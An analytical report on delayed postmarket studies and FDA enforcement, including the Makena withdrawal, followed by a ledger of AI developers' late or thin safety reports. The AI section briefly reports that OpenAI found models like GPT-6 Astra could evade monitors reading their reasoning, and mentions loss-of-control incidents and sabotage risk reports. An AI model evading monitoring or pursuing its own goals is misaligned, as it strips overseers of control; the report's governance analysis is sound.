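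The Inspector General's tally includes the remaining untitled letter but doesn't name its recipient. In *FDA Warns Company for Failing to Complete Postmarket Requirement*, Brennan (2019) called such warnings rare and named only Merck and Perrigo as earlier recipients.

None of the three named companies had much of an excuse. Merck had not submitted a protocol for a simple animal study, Perrigo had decided not to do the work, and Lymol had stopped answering letters. A company that replies promptly, agrees on a protocol and enrolls a few patients each year is probably much less likely to be penalized, even if its study is just as late.

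### Has anyone paid a fine?

The best evidence that the FDA has never fined a company for failing to follow a postmarketing requirement comes from the agency itself. A spokesperson confirmed this in September 2017, according to *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies* (Mezher, 2017), and CenterWatch's *Nearly One-Quarter of Postmarket Trial Reports Were Late or Not Filed* reported in 2022 that it was still true.

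No fine since then is publicly known. That is weaker evidence than a direct statement that there were none, but a fine would be hard to keep secret, because it requires a formal proceeding and the FDA would want other companies to hear about it. Letters are easier to miss, because the FDA generally posts warning letters over safety studies on its website but says only that it "may" post untitled ones. Four letters is therefore a minimum, and the count is least certain for the years after Brennan's article.

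Even a much higher count would be small compared with the number of late studies. At the end of fiscal 2014, 45 of the safety studies in the Inspector General's review were delayed, and the FDA had sent letters that year accepting the excuses for five of them. The review found noncompliance letters for nine of the 90 delayed PMRs of all kinds, and most of the letters it counted were about studies in children. Ten years later, 218 safety studies were off schedule.

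These figures allow a rough estimate of the expected penalty. Suppose 200 sponsors had missed a deadline without good cause and none had paid a fine. The true chance of a fine could still be as high as about 1.5%. With a $10 million fine, that chance gives an expected penalty of $150,000. The company in the worked example would need an expected penalty of $81.6 million to finish on time.

### Why the FDA acts so rarely

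The FDA has good reason not to stop the sale of a drug that patients depend on. Its request that Lymol call the shortages staff shows that it had those patients in mind. But a fine leaves the drug on the market, so concern for patients can't explain why the FDA hasn't fined anyone, except perhaps where a small company might drop the product rather than pay.

A shortage of staff is a better explanation. Wayne Pines, a health-care executive at the consultancy APCO Worldwide, told CenterWatch that the agency probably lacked the capacity to fine sponsors hundreds of times. The case against Merck, over a study that should have been easy to arrange, took seven messages before the FDA even issued a warning. The FDA also lacked reliable records of which studies were late, which made it hard to punish the companies responsible. The Inspector General found in 2016 that the FDA's database did not automatically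 flag overdue progress reports, and that the agency had not updated the status of 63 of 825 open studies for at least two years.

Still, the FDA wouldn't have to fine hundreds of companies. A few fines a year, in cases as clear as Lymol's, would show that the threat was real. Missing progress reports, such as the 101 from fiscal 2024, would be an easy place to start, because the FDA can establish that a report is missing without debating how hard it is to recruit patients. Pines also argued that getting the data matters more than collecting fines. He is right that the data matter. Of the 108 PMRs that sponsors fulfilled in fiscal 2014, 58 led the FDA to ask for some action, most often a change to the safety information on the drug's label. But that is also a reason to punish delay, since each late study may be holding up a warning that doctors need.

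The FDA's priorities probably matter as much as its staff numbers. *Pharmaceutical Drugs of Uncertain Value* (Herder, 2019), which draws on interviews with 23 current and former senior FDA officials, attributes weak enforcement to a lack of resources, poor coordination, inadequate legal powers, and opposition from companies and patients when the agency tries to withdraw an approved use. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (Herder, 2023) adds that the law under which companies pay fees to the FDA commits it to deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Officials told Herder that a promising new drug was likely to take priority over a protocol for a follow-up study. The FDA misses its own target if a review is late, but not if a company's follow-up study is late.

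FDA staff may also want to avoid damaging relationships with companies that will come back with new drugs, but the evidence for this is thinner. One official told Herder that companies treat an approval as a "vested right" and that taking it away sometimes scares the agency, but the official was talking about withdrawing a drug, which is a much bigger fight than a fine. And the FDA was willing to warn Merck publicly, even though it is one of the largest drug companies in the world.

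European regulators seem no more willing than the FDA to punish companies. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* found that sponsors were late with 61% of the obligations attached to conditional approvals in Europe and 40% of those attached to accelerated approvals in the United States. It also found that regulators in both places rarely used their legal powers. The American sample was small, but the similarity suggests the cause isn't specific to the FDA.

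FDA officials responded to Woloshin and colleagues' count of unfinished studies in 2017 by arguing that many late studies are late for good reasons, Mezher reported. They also objected that the 20% of studies described as never started included some that sponsors might have begun and later ended.

This defense is probably true of many studies, but the Inspector General's figures don't show that it's true of most. The FDA had accepted a revised timetable for 30 of the 90 delayed PMRs, and it issued good-cause letters that year for only five of the 45 delayed safety studies. It may have excused others in earlier years, and it could settle the question by publishing how many delayed studies have a good-cause letter. That would also keep companies with sound excuses from being listed with the rest.

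### Can an unused fine still change behavior?

The absence of fines doesn't prove that the power to impose them is useless, because a threat that worked perfectly would never have to be carried out. The FDA's stated practice is to give companies a chance to correct a violation before taking enforcement action, and Merck corrected its violation after a formal warning. The Inspector General also asked the FDA to look into studies that had been delayed for four or five years, and by May 2016 only one of them was still delayed. However, some of the others may already have been finished and been listed as delayed only because their records were out of date.

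But if the threat of fines were working well, there would be few late studies as well as few fines. Many safety studies are off schedule, so the most anyone can claim is that even more would have been without the threat. FDA officials said in 2017 that 89% of safety PMRs had been on schedule in 2015, but that figure includes studies that weren't yet due to start, and it doesn't show what companies would have done without the threat.

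Children's studies, which carried no fines until 2026, provide a rough comparison. In September 2024, 41% of the open ones were off schedule, compared with 25% of safety studies. The threat of fines might explain the gap, but it could just as well exist because trials in children are harder to run, or because many safety studies use existing records or laboratory animals and don't need to recruit patients.

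The 2026 change in the law allows a better test of whether fines matter even when nobody pays them. If they do, children's studies should become more punctual over the next few years compared with safety studies, whose penalties have not changed. Researchers would have to measure both against their original deadlines.

The FDA could supply more direct evidence by releasing the dates of its missed-milestone notices, the private letters that come before any public warning. Researchers could then check whether sponsors that get a notice open their studies at more hospitals or enroll patients faster in the following months than sponsors of similar late studies that don't get one. They could also check whether early notices work better. McGonigle and Bourgeois suggest that enforcement of children's studies might be more effective if the FDA could act when a sponsor misses its first milestones.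 The FDA can already do this for safety studies, and both Merck and Perrigo got their letters after failing to submit a protocol on time.

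## Withdrawing a drug whose trial failed: Makena and the 2022 law

The FDA can withdraw a drug's accelerated approval when a confirmatory trial fails, but it rarely has to, because companies usually give up the approval when asked. The owners of Makena, an injection meant to prevent preterm birth, refused for four years. In December 2022, while the FDA was still deciding the case, Congress made such withdrawals easier.

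### Two trials that disagreed

The original trial ran from 1999 to 2002 at 19 American university clinics. It enrolled 463 women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth early. The confirmatory trial enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries under nearly the same criteria. FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) gives the results of both.

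| Outcome | Original trial: Makena | Placebo | Confirmatory trial: Makena | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% | 31% | 11% | 12% |
| Birth before 32 weeks | 12% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Newborn died or had a serious complication | 11.9% | 17.2% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

The original trial was not designed to measure newborns' health, and the difference in the last row was not statistically significant. The apparent benefit in its main result, births before 37 weeks, came from an unusually high rate in the placebo group. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that 37% of untreated women would give birth that early, which was the same rate they found among the women who got the drug.

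The FDA's outside advisers raised this problem in 2006. They also voted 16 to 5 that birth before 37 weeks was not an adequate stand-in for newborns' health. The agency changed its view after new research showed that babies born between 34 and 37 weeks fare worse than babies born at term. It granted accelerated approval on February 3, 2011, after the company's third submission.

The confirmatory trial's lower rate of early births can't explain why it found no benefit. In the original trial, the drug's estimated effect on births before 37 weeks was a reduction of 16% to 46% relative to placebo. In the confirmatory trial, the estimate ranged from a 12% reduction to a 28% increase. These ranges don't overlap, so either the drug worked much better in the women who joined the original trial or that trial's result was misleading.

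### Where the twelve years went

The FDA announced the end of Makena's approval on April 6, 2023, 12 years and two months after granting it.

| Period | Length | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Approval to last trial visit, October 2018 | 92 months | Enrolling and following the women |
| To the company's announcement of failure, March 8, 2019 | 5 months | Analysis |
| To the advisory committee's meeting, October 29, 2019 | 8 months | FDA review and preparation |
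| To the proposal to withdraw, October 5, 2020 | 11 months | FDA deliberation |
| To the granting of a hearing, August 18, 2021 | 10 months | The company's request and evidence, then FDA deliberation |
| To the hearing, October 17, 2022 | 14 months | Disputes over documents, drafting questions and choosing committee members |
| To the end of approval, April 6, 2023 | 6 months | The hearing officer's report, final arguments and the decision |

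The trial took up almost two-thirds of the time, even though it had started in November 2009, 15 months before approval. Most of its 391 American participants joined before approval. After that, American women could get the drug by prescription, and the company had to recruit mainly abroad, with 61% of all participants coming from Russia and Ukraine. The trial was originally due in 2016, and the FDA extended its deadlines by two years, according to Brennan (2019), in *Makena Withdrawal?*

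The FDA's own procedures account for much of the rest. The company asked for a hearing nine days after the proposal and filed its evidence within 60 days, including an extension. The process then took another 28 months. Some of that time went on disputes with the company, but the FDA needed more than eight months just to grant the hearing. Witten, the official who presided over the hearing, reported that the FDA's acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, had stepped aside because of her earlier involvement.

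The delay in finishing the trial was probably worth far more to Makena's owners than the delay in withdrawing the drug, because most of the known sales came before the trial failed. AMAG Pharmaceuticals, which bought Makena in 2014, sold $251.6 million of it in 2015, $334.1 million in 2016 and $387.2 million in 2017, Brennan reported, before generic versions arrived in 2018. Results on the original schedule could have put the 2017 sales at risk. By 2019, the year the company announced the failure, Makena's revenue had fallen to $122.1 million, according to AMAG Pharmaceuticals (2020). After the trial was published, use of the treatment fell by 45%.

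### The company's case for keeping Makena

Covis Pharma, which took over Makena during the dispute, agreed that the confirmatory trial had not shown a benefit for newborns, but argued that the trial had studied the wrong women. These women had a lower risk of preterm birth than the women in the original trial and differed from them in race, education and substance use, among other things. Covis also said that too few of them gave birth early for a trial of that size to detect a benefit.

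The FDA answered that if Makena worked better in higher-risk women, the difference should appear within each trial. In the original trial, the drug worked no better in Black women, or in women who had previously given birth before 34 weeks, than in the others. The confirmatory trial showed no benefit in any planned subgroup, including the American women, who were nearly as many as all the participants in the original trial. A member of the advisory committee pointed out that a shortage of patients would have mattered if the results had leaned in Makena's favor, but they hadn't.

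Covis then identified 87 women in the confirmatory trial, about 5% of the total, who it said were at high risk and had benefited. It proposed limiting the drug to similar women during a new trial. But it had chosen the group after seeing the results and switched to a new measure, the time from joining the trial to delivery, which counted stillbirths and miscarriages the same as live births. Covis itself called the analysis "hypothesis generating," and while such an analysis can reasonably justify a new trial, it is weak support for continued approval.

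Outside evidence was less clear-cut than the FDA's own analysis suggests. In 2021 a research group published a combined analysis of 31 trials of progesterone-type drugs. The analysis found fewer births before 34 weeks among high-risk women given Makena's active ingredient, according to *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023), and the company cited it as support. The FDA found no benefit in the five of those trials that it considered relevant to Makena.

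The two sides also disagreed about whether a new trial would be easier with the drug on or off the market. Covis cited surveys suggesting that patients and doctors preferred to join research on an approved drug. The patient survey asked whether women would take a drug that researchers were still studying, but not whether they would accept the chance of a placebo. The first trial's trouble enrolling Americans is better evidence than these surveys. The patient representative on the committee said that if Makena were on the market, she would find a way to get it instead of joining a trial. Witten agreed that approval would make recruitment harder but thought the decision should rest mainly on the drug's benefits and risks.

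Covis also warned that if Makena were withdrawn, pharmacies would mix their own versions under looser manufacturing standards, and Black women, who have higher rates of preterm birth, would lose the only approved treatment. Witten replied that withdrawal might also reduce this mixing, and that access to a drug has little value without evidence that it works. Makena also had known risks, including blood clots and depression, and required up to 20 weekly injections.

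The advisers' votes became much more decisive over the three years. In October 2019 they had voted only nine to seven for withdrawal, and five of the six practicing obstetricians wanted to keep Makena on the market, according to AMAG. The committee at the 2022 hearing voted:

- 15 to 0 that the confirmatory trial had not verified a benefit for newborns
- 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show the drug to be effective
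- 14 to 1 against leaving it on the market during a new trial

The 2022 committee had ten practicing obstetricians, so nearly all of them must have favored removal. Some members were new since the earlier committee, and they had more research to consider, so the delay did add some certainty.

On March 7, 2023, Covis said it would withdraw Makena voluntarily but wanted time to use up its stock and let patients finish their 21-week courses. Axios' *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment* (2023) reported that the FDA refused to wait, although doctors could still prescribe doses already distributed. According to Pink Sheet's *Makena*, the agency's drug center had wanted a formal order because it would give a definite date and remove the generic versions at the same time.

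### What Congress changed

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) became law on December 29, 2022. Its new withdrawal procedure didn't apply to Makena because the FDA had already proposed withdrawing the drug. The table shows how the act's main changes might have affected a similar case.

| Change | How it works | Likely effect on a case like Makena |
|---|---|---|
| Early start | The FDA may require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, or by a set time afterward | Little, if starting is enough, since Makena's trial had started |
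| Conditions | The FDA sets conditions by the date of approval, such as enrollment targets, a protocol and milestones | Clear evidence, years earlier, that enrollment was in trouble |
| Progress reports | The company reports every 180 days | Earlier warning, but no remedy |
| Faster withdrawal | The company gets notice, a meeting and a written appeal in place of the old hearing, and the public can comment | Perhaps two years saved |
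| Prohibited act | Failing to pursue the trial with due diligence, or to report on time, breaks the law | Little, since the company kept enrolling women abroad |

Under the new withdrawal procedure, a company can still ask for an advisory committee, but only if no committee has already advised on the withdrawal. Makena's committee had met in 2019, a year before the withdrawal was proposed. The person who decides the appeal must be independent of the officials who proposed the withdrawal.

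The 2022 law made lack of diligence a prohibited act, which exposes a company to court orders and prosecution. But it did not extend the schedule of fines for missed safety studies to confirmatory trials, so the FDA still lacks a modest penalty. An approval also does not end automatically when a trial fails or runs late. The FDA has to start the withdrawal process, and in Makena's case it did so 19 months after the failure was announced.

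Two experts whom Craven interviewed disagreed about how much the reforms would have helped. Joseph Ross, a professor at Yale, thought they made late trials and drawn-out withdrawals less likely. Daniel Aaron, a legal scholar then at Harvard, noted that they would not have stopped the FDA from approving Makena on weak evidence, and that the new withdrawal procedures were still long. Both are probably right, since Ross was talking about what happens after approval and Aaron mainly about the approval itself.

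### How far along must a trial be?

Congress did not define "under way." The FDA proposed a definition in January 2025, a month after publishing broader draft guidance on accelerated approval. *When is a Confirmatory Trial “Underway” or Conducted with “Due Diligence”* (Tobolowsky, Raver and Valentine, 2025) lists the definition's three conditions: the trial must have a target completion date consistent with prompt work, the company's progress and plans must make timely completion likely, and enrollment must have begun.

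The FDA may ask a company to enroll many more patients than the first one before approval. If approval is likely to drive patients away from a trial, the draft recommends that the company complete "all or a significant portion" of enrollment first. This applies especially to trials that use a placebo group or enroll the same kind of patients the approval would cover, and Makena's trial did both.

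Requiring a company to finish enrolling its trial before approval would nearly abolish accelerated approval for a drug like Makena. Women started treatment by the 21st week of pregnancy and stopped by the 37th, so the main results for the last woman to enroll would have been available within months. By the time enrollment was complete, the company would be almost ready to report whether the drug worked. The rule makes more sense for a cancer drug, where a fully enrolled trial may still need years to show whether patients live longer.

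Under the draft, a trial also may not have to be under way if the disease is very rare and patients badly need a treatment, or if the company can confirm a rare-disease drug's benefit without assigning patients at random. If one trial is designed to supply both the early measure and the later proof of benefit, the FDA will generally count it as under way as long as it is expected to finish on time. RAPS reported that, under the December draft, the FDA would not consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial was not feasible.

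Neither draft is binding, and in May 2026 FDA's web page for *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* still described it as a draft. The draft approach to due diligence is also fairly lenient. It emphasizes providing enough resources, watching enrollment and fixing problems, so a company that misses its completion date might still count as diligent. That is fair to a company that has tried hard, but it makes the prohibited act difficult to prove.

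Decisions made before the drafts appeared show how little enrollment the FDA could accept. In February 2024 it approved Amtagvi, a treatment for advanced melanoma, although a month earlier the drug's confirmatory trial had randomized only five of a planned 670 patients and opened 10 of about 120 sites. In March the agency refused to approve Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab for two uses because of enrollment in the confirmatory trials. Regeneron had begun only a preliminary safety stage of those trials and had not reached the randomized part. Other differences between the drugs may also have affected the decisions.

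This is a reason to be careful with the finding that early starts are associated with faster results. The companies in those comparisons may have started in earnest, while a company that only needs to satisfy a rule can enroll a few patients and then slow down. The number of patients enrolled at approval and the recent monthly enrollment rate would be much more informative than whether the trial had started.

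### Forced and voluntary withdrawals

Fortune (2023) called Makena the first drug with accelerated approval that the FDA had formally forced off the market. The agency had earlier withdrawn Avastin's approval for breast cancer over its maker's objections, but Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers. By June 30, 2022, the FDA's drug center had granted 282 accelerated approvals. Companies had confirmed the benefit of 140, and confirmation was still pending for 108. The other 34 had been withdrawn, nearly all voluntarily.

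Covis argued that the FDA had let other drugs, including the lung cancer drug Iressa, stay on the market after failed trials. The FDA replied that Iressa's failed trial had still shown a clear effect in some patients, and that Makena, unlike any of Covis's examples, had failed on the same measure that had justified its approval. Iressa shows that withdrawal needn't be permanent. Its maker eventually withdrew it, then ran trials that identified a genetic mutation in the tumors of patients who benefited, and won a new approval for those patients.

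Pepaxto, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, was the first drug to go through the new withdrawal procedure. Pink Sheet's *FDA One Step Closer To Makena Withdrawal* noted that its maker, Oncopeptides, appealed, and that the FDA gave the decision to Peter Marks, who ran its separate center for biological products. The FDA proposed the withdrawal in July 2023 and Marks ordered it in February 2024, about seven months later, compared with 30 months for Makena. At the same speed, Makena would have lost its approval in May 2021, almost two years earlier than it did.

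Pepaxto was an easier case, though. Oncopeptides had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021, so patients and sales did not depend on the outcome as they had with Makena. The new procedure also did not shorten the wait before the FDA proposes a withdrawal. The FDA warned doctors about the trial's results in July 2021 but did not formally propose withdrawing the drug until two years later, partly because the company agreed to give up the approval and then changed its mind.

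The 2026 withdrawals are harder to classify.

| Drug and use | Accelerated approval | Approval ended | Time | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makena, preterm birth | February 2011 | April 2023 | 12 years 2 months | Forced, under the old procedure |
| Pepaxto, multiple myeloma | February 2021 | February 2024 | 3 years | Forced, under the new procedure |
| Tazverik, epithelioid sarcoma | January 2020 | June 2026 | 6 years 5 months | After a safety signal; not established as forced |
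| Tazverik, follicular lymphoma | June 2020 | June 2026 | 6 years | After a safety signal; not established as forced |
| Zepzelca, small cell lung cancer | June 2020 | September 2026 | 6 years 3 months | After a failed trial; not established as forced |

Tazverik's approvals ended after its confirmatory trial produced a sign of possible harm, according to IntuitionLabs. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that Zepzelca's trial failed to show longer survival. The FDA formally withdraws an approval even when the company requests it, so a withdrawal date alone doesn't show that the agency forced the company to give up the approval. A published proposal to withdraw the approval and an appeal by the company would be much better evidence of that.

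Zepzelca's maker also had less to lose than Makena's. The FDA had approved the drug in October 2025, combined with Tecentriq, as maintenance treatment for the same cancer, and that approval remains in effect.

All of these drugs got their accelerated approvals before FDORA, so they don't show how well the powers to require an early start to confirmatory trials or to set enrollment targets work. Pepaxto is the only established case of the faster withdrawal procedure being used. It shows that the FDA can act in months, but a company with a large, profitable product might contest a withdrawal for much longer, including in court.

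### How many patients take drugs that are later withdrawn

Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues found in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* that withdrawn uses of cancer drugs had typically stayed approved for just under four years if the confirmatory trial was under way at approval, and about seven if it was not. Tazverik's and Zepzelca's times fall between those figures.

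How long a drug was approved is a rough guide to how many patients were exposed to it. Pepaxto's approval lasted three years, but the company sold the drug in the United States for less than one. Makena's use had dropped well before its approval ended, and some patients could still get it afterward.

Counting treatments gives a more direct measure. One study found that 26.1% of treatment starts in its cohort used a therapy that was later withdrawn. This figure can't be applied to cancer patients in general without knowing how the researchers chose the cohort. A group selected for its eligibility for drugs with accelerated approval would have a much higher rate than a typical group. The figure also doesn't measure harm. Some patients may have benefited from a drug that failed on average, while others may have missed an older treatment that would have worked better.

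## Listing what AI developers have postponed

Unlike drug companies, AI developers don't have to file yearly reports on the work they have postponed, so any record of it has to come from company pages, campaigners and journalists. The list below covers well-documented cases from 2024 to 2026, including promises that companies kept.

| Promise | Due | What the company delivered | When | How complete |
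|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: evaluate its models every three months | End of a three-month interval, 2024 | The evaluations | Three days late | Some lacked basic techniques |
| OpenAI: safety report on Deep Research | No date | A system card | Weeks after release, early 2025 | Not established |
| Google: safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | No date | A six-page model card | April 16, 2025, 22 days after release | No mention of outside testers |
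| Google: technical report on Gemini 2.5 | After "general availability" | A longer report | Late June 2025 | More detailed than the card |
| Google: report on dangerous capabilities | "Coming soon" (April 2025) | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Meta: safety report on Llama 4 | No date | A model card | By April 9, 2025 | Short on detail |
| OpenAI: safety report on GPT-4.1 | No date | Nothing | Declined | OpenAI said the model did not need one |
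| Anthropic: sabotage reports on models clearly beyond Claude Opus 4.5 | No date | A report on Opus 4.6 | February 10, 2026 | Public version redacted; an outside reviewer saw the full text |
| OpenAI: risk assessments under its new framework | At each launch | System cards based on an older framework | June to September 2026 | No risk tiers |
| Anthropic: a Risk Report every three to six months | Late August 2026 | Its second Risk Report | August 14, 2026 | Disclosed a serious lapse |
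| OpenAI: test details for GPT-6 Astra | Release day, September 3, 2026 | A system card | The same day | Six logged changes in the first month |

### What the companies had pledged

Most of the 2025 entries stem from voluntary pledges that Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote at length. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other leading developers agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. Each report was to include the safety evaluations the company had run, as far as it could responsibly disclose them. In October 2023, Google also agreed to a G7 code of conduct that calls for public reporting on what advanced systems can and can't do.

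The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a campaign group's timeline of the Gemini case, quotes two of the commitments. Companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in the assessment.

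None of the quoted passages gives a date for publishing anything, so a developer can release a model, report on it months later, and still claim to have kept its word.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use on March 25, 2025, under the label "Experimental". The company claimed the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so the White House pledge seems to cover it. But Google published nothing about safety testing. Transformer, an AI newsletter, noted that the word "safety" did not appear in the announcement.

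Google then gave two explanations that are hard to reconcile. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, according to PauseAI, Gemini's head of product told TechCrunch that there was no model card because Google considered the release experimental. That would mean the report was not yet due, rather than late as the first explanation implied.

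Google released the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card on April 16. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that the card was six pages long and that an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". The card did not mention outside testers. On April 28, Google added that outside testers had been involved, but did not name them.

The "experimental" label is a weak excuse for the card's delay. PauseAI describes the "Preview" version that Google released with the card as essentially the same model as the experimental one. Google supported this in a footnote to a later edition of the card, which explained that the model it had first called "Preview" was now "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". So the card described the model people had been using since March, and Google could have published the card then if it had been ready.

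Google made two further promises in its April *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). It said that the report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon" and that a technical report would follow after the 2.5 series became generally available. The second promise had no deadline, and Google decides when a series is generally available. The technical report that appeared in late June was therefore on time by Google's terms, though it came three months after the public got the model.

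Google took even longer to explain the role of government testers. In April it did not answer when Fortune asked directly whether British or American agencies had examined the model. In August a spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared it with the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the institute received the model only after its release on March 25.

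That month 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, which misdates the summit to February 2024. The lawmakers wanted Google to:

- define deployment as the point when the public can use a model
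- publish evaluation reports on a set timeline
- name its outside testers and give the exact dates of their work

A Google spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its public commitments. The spokesperson added that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

This denial is reasonable on some points. Google says it tested the model before release, as the Seoul text requires, and the words "as appropriate" left the use of outside evaluations to its judgment. PauseAI claims only that Google broke the "spirit" of that commitment. The complaint about government testers is stronger, since Google had promised to explain their role and did not do so for more than four months. Google can argue that the White House pledge allows a three-week delay because it sets no deadline, but by that reasoning it would allow a delay of any length.

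Google has also put testing before release. In *Gemini 2.5*, a blog post about updates to the same family of models, it said it was taking extra time to evaluate the safety of Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode, because the mode was at the frontier of what models could do.

### Other late, thin or missing reports

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that carries out long research tasks, weeks before it published the system card. Nolan describes Meta's card for Llama 4 as about as brief and limited as Google's. A ledger that recorded only dates would not show whether a card was thin or thorough.

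OpenAI said in 2025 that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", and noted that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. This is a better excuse than Google's, because the White House pledge covers only models that advance the state of the art, and outsiders can check benchmark scores. Google, by contrast, had claimed that its model was ahead. GPT-4.1 probably belongs under "excused", although it is uncomfortable that OpenAI decides which of its own models count.

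The 2026 dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers is more serious because California law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, commits the company to assessing its models for four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can't reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI also promised to publish details of these assessments when it launches a model.

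OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a risk tier for any of them, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges at least three violations of the law, each carrying a penalty of up to $1 million. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, but the Midas Project points out that this framework has no assessment for loss of control.

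OpenAI has a small defense in the wording of the new framework, which commits it to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". Forlini describes tiers from one to three in every category, but the framework defines none for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI considers too new a field. That leaves nine missing tiers, one for each of the other three categories in each of three releases. Ratings under the older framework can substitute for some of them, such as the Critical rating for Astra's hacking ability.

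The clearest gap is in loss of control. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. The new framework makes the ability to evade such monitoring part of Tier 2 for loss of control. Astra might still fall short of Tier 2, which also requires reliably evading detection by a variety of methods, and OpenAI thought the weakness might be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. But OpenAI had assigned itself the work of deciding whether Astra reached Tier 2, and it published this evidence without a decision.

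*California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over 80 loss-of-control incidents. A lawsuit over incidents does not by itself settle whether OpenAI had to publish the tiers.

### Anthropic's missed and kept deadlines

Anthropic has described its shortfalls in unusual detail, which makes it easier to criticize. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the review, which is on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month interval ended. It said the extra days let its teams get better at drawing out the model's abilities.

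Anthropic then extended the interval to six months. It explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. This explanation is plausible, and a three-day delay hardly matters, but the extension was about 30 times as long as the delay. Anthropic also approved the extension itself, whereas a drug company that needs more time for a study in children has to ask the FDA.

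The other shortfalls in the review probably mattered more than the three days. Some evaluations did not let the model reason step by step or take the best of several attempts, so they may have understated what it could do. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. The company judged the risk minimal in every case.

Anthropic kept its promise to write sabotage risk reports. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Under its policy at the time, crossing that threshold would have required a formal argument that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. To avoid relying on a subjective judgment about the threshold, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more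 capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026.

Anthropic also gave the unredacted text to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR reviewed both the February version and a revised one received on March 3, and it expected Anthropic to update the public version to match. An auditor should therefore save both versions, because later readers may not find the first one.

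Anthropic has also met its deadline for Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of all its deployed models together. It published the second on August 14, 2026, about ten days before the six-month limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in the report that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months with those filters off, and it judged safety less favorably than it had in February. The blogger thezvi, who had been skeptical of these reports, admitted in *Anthropic Risk Report* to having been wrong, because Anthropic was disclosing alarming facts that it could have kept to itself.

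A report can be published on time and still not support its conclusions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, concludes that Anthropic's February Risk Report does not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. This is a judgment of the argument and does not mean that METR thought the risk was high. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of the FDA's acceptance of a final report. The company's chief executive and another officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate.

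### From commitments to public goals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the stronger ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry. It also introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that the company grades itself on but does not regard as "hard commitments".

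It had already dropped a smaller commitment in March 2025, which was to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It explained that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. That may be right, but the change also removed a deadline for deciding what would count as a dangerous result.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the larger revision. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests did not prove them dangerous. More powerful models were available before longer studies ended. Governments had been slow to act, and one company might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

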